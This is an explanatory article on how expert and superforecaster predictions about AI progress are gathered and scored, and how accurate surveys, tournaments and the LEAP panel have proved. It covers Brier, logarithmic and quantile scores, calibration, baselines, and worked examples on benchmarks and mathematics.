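# Accuracy of expert forecasts about AI progress and how to evaluate them

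## What is an expert forecast about AI, and how is it scored?

An AI forecast is a prediction about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by a given date, how widely people will use it, or how it will affect work, energy and science. AI researchers, company executives, economists, policy specialists and generalist forecasters publish these forecasts, and policymakers consult them when deciding what to prepare for. Surveys of AI researchers go back more than a decade, so the dates for many predictions have passed. Meteorologists developed the first tools for checking forecasts in the 1950s, to reward honest forecasts and compare forecasters (Witkowski et al., 2021). Psychologists later applied these tools to political forecasts.

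### Forms of forecast

Much of what the public knows about expert opinion on AI comes from surveys of researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, emailed a survey to leading AI scientists, and 352 of them answered. For each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay, they estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding. Grace repeated the survey in 2022. Surveys reach many people, but the answers can depend heavily on wording. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay comparing the two surveys, gives an example from 2016. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave a median answer of 2061. When asked the same about every occupation, they gave 2138. The 77-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

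In a tournament, participants answer a common set of questions over a fixed period and receive scores as the outcomes become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, runs seasonal contests on all kinds of events. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported.

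A standing panel is a group of people who answer new questions at regular intervals. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three monthly rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Depending on the question, panelists give the probability of an event, a single number, or quantiles (a middle estimate with a lower and an upper one). Panels usually publish the median answer, which can hide wide disagreement. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter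 gave less than 30%.

A scenario describes a whole course of events, and becomes a forecast once someone attaches numbers to it. LEAP offers three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, an effective collaborator; and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one. More elaborate scenarios combine many dated events. Each event can be checked, but the whole sequence is far less likely than any single event. Five independent events with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all happening, so it is fairer to score each event separately.

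Other forecasts are individual statements, usually from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The remark is informative, and at least one professional forecaster gave it a lot of weight, but it is nearly impossible to score because "might" could mean a 10% chance or a 70% chance.

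### Who counts as an expert

In Grace's surveys, an expert was anyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For LEAP, which defines experts more broadly, Murphy and colleagues sought the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The people who responded differed from those invited. Some 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that their main results barely changed.

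Publications, citations and job titles measure knowledge of the subject, not accuracy at forecasting. Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy. LEAP's superforecasters either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, or were later high performers on the public site Good Judgment Open. They earned the title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, and they don't have to know how a language model works to qualify.

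### What the political record showed

The case for judging forecasters by their track record rather than their credentials comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and compared them with what happened. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat all the experts. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock names serious overconfidence as the major finding.

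This result doesn't prove that experts know nothing, as people often claim. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, points out that the experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, nor did whether the question fell in the expert's own field, but style of thinking did. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea everywhere hedgehogs, and those who drew on many sources and changed their minds readily foxes. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, though by modest margins, while the hedgehogs lost to both.

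IARPA's tournament then tested whether some people are reliably better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of forecasts on 199 questions, with volunteers randomly assigned to training and to teams. A training module of about 45 minutes improved accuracy for the rest of the year, and teams beat people working alone. The top 2% of forecasters from the first year worked in elite teams in the second. They pulled further ahead, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* also reports that high accuracy held up two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to be more accurate if they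 reasoned well, knew more about politics and were open-minded, and if they spent longer on a question and revised their answer often.

The tournament provides limited evidence about forecasting AI. In the second year, superforecasters had talented teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so their lead reflects effort and teammates as well as ability. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, whereas LEAP's questions are about 2030 and 2040. Political knowledge also helped, so the results don't show that generalists can do without knowledge of the subject.

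### What makes a question resolvable

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is known and someone judges it against criteria fixed in advance. The criteria need to specify the event or quantity, the deadline, the source that will determine the outcome, and what happens if that source fails. For example, LEAP's panel forecasts the highest accuracy any AI model will have reached by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

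The rules limit the question to the three original tiers of difficulty, because Epoch AI was about to add a fourth. The answer is taken from Epoch AI's own reports. If the original problems change, the Forecasting Research Institute will commission a test on the April 2025 version. If Epoch AI stops reporting, perhaps because models score above 90% and the test is no longer interesting, at least three outside specialists will help decide the answer. If a model turns out to have been trained on the problems, the institute can adjust or discard the result. Even questions written this carefully sometimes fail. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in schools because too many panelists had misread it.

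A question's resolution criteria can also describe a different event from the one people have in mind. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, about the Millennium Prize question. Under LEAP's criteria, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

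On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news and called its own process "deliberately unhurried" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). Because of the two-year wait, this proof cannot resolve the LEAP question as a yes before September 2028. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will therefore earn an almost perfect score, while a panelist who gave 60% because they expected AI to solve such a problem by then will score badly, even though AI did solve one.

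### Single outcomes and hit rates

Even when a question resolves clearly, one outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast probability was a good one. If one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 60%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 7 to 6. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

Only a large set of outcomes can separate good probabilities from bad ones. One question in the IARPA tournament, asked in September 2011, was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without such a death. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death,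 and the question resolved as a yes. Trained teams ended up with a worse score on that question than untrained people working alone. Their forecasts may still have been reasonable, since nobody had foreseen the stabbing and events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

A simple way to score a forecaster is to count how often they were right. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions in each edition, and its authors publicly grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Giving half credit matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It raises that batch's score from 20% to 45%. The authors are grading their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every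 verdict and advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

A 48% hit rate can't be judged without knowing how hard the predictions were. As the State of AI Report notes, most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing or a particular benchmark falling within twelve months, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have a high hit rate. For example, a forecaster who made ten predictions that each had a 90% chance of coming true and got eight right would have twice the hit rate of one who made ten that each had a 20% chance and got four right. But the first would have been expected to get nine right and the second only two, so the first did slightly worse than expected and the second did twice as well.

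Differences in difficulty also make hit rates unreliable for comparisons over time. The report's rate, with half credit, fell from 75% for its 2019 predictions to 45% for its 2025 predictions, but it is unclear from these figures whether the authors got worse or picked harder targets. A hit rate also treats all misses alike. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The prediction did miss its one-year deadline, but attaching a probability to it would have given evaluators more information.

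### Scoring rules

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same scale. Mellers and colleagues use Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. For questions with two possible answers, its scores are exactly double those from the version used here.

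The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a simpler rule, which awards points equal to the probability given to the right answer, as an example of one that is not proper, meaning that it does not reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Under the simpler rule, reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while exaggerating to 100% earns 0.70. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and no other report does better than 70%. Under any proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to proper rules for this reason.

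The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It treats overconfidence much more harshly:

| Stated probability of an event that did not happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

The choice of scoring rule depends on how bad it is to be certain and wrong. For most comparisons, the choice doesn't matter much. Mellers and colleagues repeated their analysis with the logarithmic rule and with a third, more lenient one, and their main results held.

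For many AI questions the answer is a quantity, and forecasters give quantiles. If someone's 75th percentile for a benchmark result is 60, they see a 75% chance that the result will be 60 or lower. The quantile score compares the forecast q with the outcome y. For a quantile of level τ (0.75 here), the penalty is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At the 75th percentile, a guess one point too low is penalized three times as much as a guess one point too high. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their actual 75th percentile.

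For example, LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28% for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Suppose one forecaster gave those numbers and a more confident one gave 16%, 18% and 20%. If the share turns out to be 18%, the first forecaster's average penalty is 1.58 and the second's is 0.33. If it turns out to be 30%, the penalties are 4.25 and 5.67. A narrow range lowers the penalty only if the outcome falls in or near it. A single point estimate can be scored by its distance from the outcome.

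### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score combines three factors that are worth separating: calibration, discrimination, and the uncertainty of the events themselves, which the forecaster cannot control. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

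Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance, and six of them happen. The forecaster gives ten other events a 20% chance, and one happens. The squared differences between forecast and outcome add up to 2.8 for the first group and 1.0 for the second. Dividing the total, 3.8, by the 20 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.19. Overall, 7 of the 20 events happen, or 35%.

| Forecast | Share that happened | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from overall 35% |
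|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Average | 35% | 0.025 | 0.0625 |

The average of the third column, 0.025, is the calibration error. The average of the last column, 0.0625, measures discrimination, because it grows as the two groups move away from the overall rate in opposite directions. Inherent uncertainty is the overall rate times its complement, 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and it is largest when half of all events happen. The score is then

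Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + inherent uncertainty

0.19 = 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2275

Discrimination is subtracted because more of it lowers the score. (The technical literature calls it "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving.) Had the forecaster said 60% and 10% instead, the calibration error would be zero and the score would fall to 0.165. But with only ten forecasts per group, even a forecaster whose 80% and 20% were the true probabilities would show a calibration error of 0.016 on average, by chance.

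A forecaster can have either skill without much of the other. One who said 35% every time would have perfect calibration on these twenty events but no discrimination, so the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's foxes did better than his hedgehogs in both calibration and discrimination. The superforecasters were well calibrated, but Mellers and colleagues attribute a large part of their lead to discrimination. Calibration in that tournament was worst at the very top of the scale. When volunteers said 100% early in the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

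### Baselines and skill

Scores still depend on how hard the questions are, so the last step is to compare them with the score of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that takes no special insight. The usual measure of skill is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. Against a baseline of always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, the invented forecaster has a skill of 24%. Against always saying 35%, which scores 0.2275, the skill drops to 16%. The second baseline is harder to beat but slightly unfair, because nobody knew in advance that 35% of the events would happen.

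When there is a history of similar events, Laplace's rule of succession gives a baseline that anyone could have used at the time. If something has happened in s of the last n periods, the rule gives a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it happens in the next one. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's combined forecasts clearly beat this rule. The margin was smaller on the 56 questions about AI: 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 for all questions. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

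Choosing a baseline takes judgment, especially in a fast-moving field like AI. By mid-2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the prizes began, which suggests a rate of 4% a year. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prizes, about a century old on average, he estimated. One solution in a century gives a rate of about 1% a year for the whole set. Both rates come from a period when AI could not do research mathematics.

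For forecasts of quantities, the baseline is usually either "no change" or "the trend continues". "No change" is too easy to beat when a quantity is growing fast, so a forecast can do well against it and still show no skill against the trend. Driverless cars made an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland expected the share to double every year, and forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median LEAP expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. If the 2027 share is 2.2%, Mayland's forecast will score very well against a baseline of no change, but it will show no skill against a baseline of annual doubling because it is identical to that baseline.

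Forecasters should also answer the same questions at the same time. In the second year of the IARPA tournament, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, on the scale from 0 to 2. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. So superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people were in the last, with weeks or months of extra news. Participants could choose their questions, so Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question to prevent anyone from gaining by picking easy ones.

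A Brier score measures the distance between probabilities and outcomes, regardless of how the forecaster chose the probabilities. Three forecasters can all score 0.19 even if one had the current facts wrong, another knew the facts but misread their significance, and a third misjudged how fast things would change.

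## How accurate have AI researchers and skilled forecasters been?

AI researchers and skilled forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, at least on the questions that have come due since 2022. The evidence is uneven. The organisers of one tournament have scored 38 questions. AI researchers have answered four rounds of a large survey, but its main question has no outcome yet. The early questions for LEAP, a standing panel, are only now coming due.

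### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters deliberated in four stages over four months. They made their last updates on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in September 2025.

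Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH, competition problems for school students; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. For a fourth question, participants forecast the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. Both groups had thought all four outcomes unlikely. The penalties below treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event and each group's figure as a single forecast.

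| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters | Brier penalty (experts, superforecasters) | Logarithmic penalty (experts, superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62, 0.82 | 1.54, 2.38 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.56, 0.86 | 1.39, 2.63 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32, 0.64 | 0.83, 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84, 0.95 | 2.45, 3.77 |
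| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58, 0.82 | 1.55, 2.60 |

Someone who said 50% on all four questions would have had a Brier penalty of 0.25 and a logarithmic penalty of 0.69, and both groups did much worse than that. On the Olympiad gold question, the Brier rule hardly distinguishes between the groups, because 2.3% and 8.6% are both close to zero and the event happened. The logarithmic rule separates them more clearly, because the difference in penalties depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' figure was almost four times as high.

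One such miss could be bad luck, but four in the same direction are harder to explain that way. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once, so the real joint probabilities were higher. But the chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3% chance of what happened, and the experts' at most 8.6%.

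Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions suited these baselines because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move a participant from the middle of the field to the top sixth. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues". These results combine all subjects.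 On the AI benchmarks alone, "no change" would have done poorly, because scores rose further than most participants expected.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and domain experts 60 times as much.

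Domain experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, which may help explain why the two groups' overall scores were similar. The four AI questions are therefore limited evidence about expertise, because someone who knew nothing about AI but expected every technology to advance quickly would also have beaten the superforecasters on them. Accuracy on the 38 questions was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

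### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's surveys, which she runs through the research project AI Impacts, give a longer record. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and whose results came out in September 2026. In each round, Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents about machines doing every task and others about machines doing every occupation. They call the first milestone high-level machine intelligence.

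| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the source for the 2023 figures. The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 round. The 2016 forecast placed the milestone 45 years away, and the 2024 forecast placed it 18 years away. The largest shift in the forecast date, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

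None of these dates can be scored yet, but the revisions give some indication of accuracy. If a forecaster already uses all the available evidence, new evidence should move the estimate later about as often as earlier. The date for all tasks moved earlier in every round, by 1, 13 and 5 years, which suggests that researchers kept underestimating how much progress was coming. But these are only three revisions, and the date for all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier.

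The people surveyed also changed. For the first two rounds, Grace invited authors from two conferences, and from 2023 she invited authors from six leading conferences and journals. In 2024 her team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people they had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, her team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field and so to be surveyed.

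### How wording and averaging change the dates

The two milestones in the table are almost the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should come first. Yet in every round, the forecast date for occupations has been more than half a century later. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey does not establish why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it.

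A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. Half of the respondents say when a milestone will reach a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it will happen within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of this happening within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for a 40-year period. For occupations, the median answer was 70 years for a 50% chance, but respondents asked about a 50-year period gave a probability of only 10%.

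The headline date of 2047 also depends on how the answers are combined. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace's team fits a smooth curve through each person's points, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then averages the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. That year may not match any respondent's own answer, and a few people with very confident early dates can raise the average considerably in the early years.

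Adamczewski tried combining the answers about tasks and occupations and taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, but is much more confident that any summary should show the range of opinion.

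Changing the method moved the date by 26 years using the same answers, while eight years of progress in AI, from 2016 to 2024, moved the published date by 19 years. The comparison between rounds is still useful, because Grace's team asked similar questions and combined the answers in a similar way each time. A single date such as 2042 is much less informative on its own. Even the 2016 figure depends on how the answers are summarised. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for the full automation of labour, while the combined curve gave 122 years.

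### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The predicted dates for many of the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey have now passed. An analyst scored the median answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Respondents had estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The analyst therefore used the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a lab to do the work.

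By this count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about nine. To see whether the researchers had predicted too slow or too fast a pace, the analyst also scored altered versions of their forecasts. The last two rows of the table are simple baselines.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Researchers' median answers | 0.21 |
| Same answers, every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
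| Same answers, every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Same answers, shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 31%, the share of milestones reached | 0.21 |

The researchers' timing was about right on average, and shuffling their answers among the milestones made the score much worse, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. But they did no better than someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, a rate that nobody knew in 2016. The scoring method also put the researchers at a disadvantage by rounding their probabilities down. If a researcher gave a milestone a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, the method used 10% for the years in between.

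The researchers' errors in different fields partly cancelled out. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given a 50% chance that AI would fold laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, and a 90% chance that it would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within six. Neither had happened. The Angry Birds error may not reflect poor forecasting, because it seems no leading lab had seriously tried to build an AI that could win the game.

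The score also depends on a few close calls. For example, an AI had beaten 99.8% of players at the strategy game StarCraft but not the very best, who were the subject of the question. The analyst first counted that as a success and later reversed the decision. That change and one other moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. ChatGPT-style systems were also close to writing a high school essay that would get high marks. Counting that milestone as reached would have moved the score to 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

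The later surveys give less reason for confidence. Respondents in 2022 still thought several of these milestones were about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had already reached. By the summer of 2026, the date by which the 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone had passed for 28 of the original 32, so a new scoring would have much more evidence.

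### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's questions are more precise than those in the surveys, and most concern dates from 2026 to 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute compares some forecasts with outcomes in its posts on each round. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, gives a fuller comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Neither source gives a score for the panel as a whole.

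| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
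| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% (experts) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026, not yet formally accepted |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly from a different batch of problems, since the set changes over time.

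This miss was less dramatic than it looks. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), only two of which no model had solved before. The median forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was 19 points too low. The experts still showed some skill compared with the easiest baseline, a forecast of no change from 7%, which would have been 26 points too low.

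An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group METR measures time horizons on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a forecasting round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When the round opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was slightly below both medians, with more than seven months of the year left. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of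 the year.

Superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts did. In the same round, they gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028. Experts gave the same chance by 2030, and the public by 2037.

The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low partly because the panelists started from poor data. The organisers told them that generative AI was assisting 2% of US work hours. Murphy and colleagues later revised the figure for November 2024 to 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The 5.7% reported for the end of 2025 is within that 2024 range. Some of the apparent surprise could therefore be a correction to the starting point, so the question is weak evidence about whether the panel misjudged the speed of adoption.

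Some forecasters came closer than the medians. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, and about 23% of experts expected at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030. Across the panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. Someone whose middle estimate was too low may still have given a reasonable probability to what happened. A calibration test would need to check how often outcomes landed above people's 75th percentiles, which should happen about a quarter of the time if they are well calibrated. Even then, outcomes on AI progress questions tend to move in the same direction, so a single year could produce many misses at once.

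On average, panelists have since raised their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large an impact AI would have by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. However, 74% of these respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

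The panel's long-range dates show that precise definitions do not remove all the problems found in the surveys. Experts in the 2026 round put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. They were given a definition that requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on 90% of their tasks, only in occupations that are mainly non-physical. AI researchers had given an earlier date, 2042, for the harder target of doing every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than any worker. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's requirement that most panelists agree the milestone has been reached.

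LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress has a similar complication, because Murphy and colleagues asked what the average panelist will say in 2030. The question will therefore resolve on opinion rather than on a measurement of AI. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, also objected that the summary misreported the answers. For these reasons, the reported 23% for rapid progress is a poor guide to how likely experts thought AI was to reach those capabilities.

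### Forecasts about mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students, by 2051, and of devising and proving theorems fit for top journals by 2066. They expected AI to reach the other 30 milestones sooner, including writing a bestselling novel.

Todd reports that the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey, about 28 years before the median date. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast would have been far off even without the Navier–Stokes solution.

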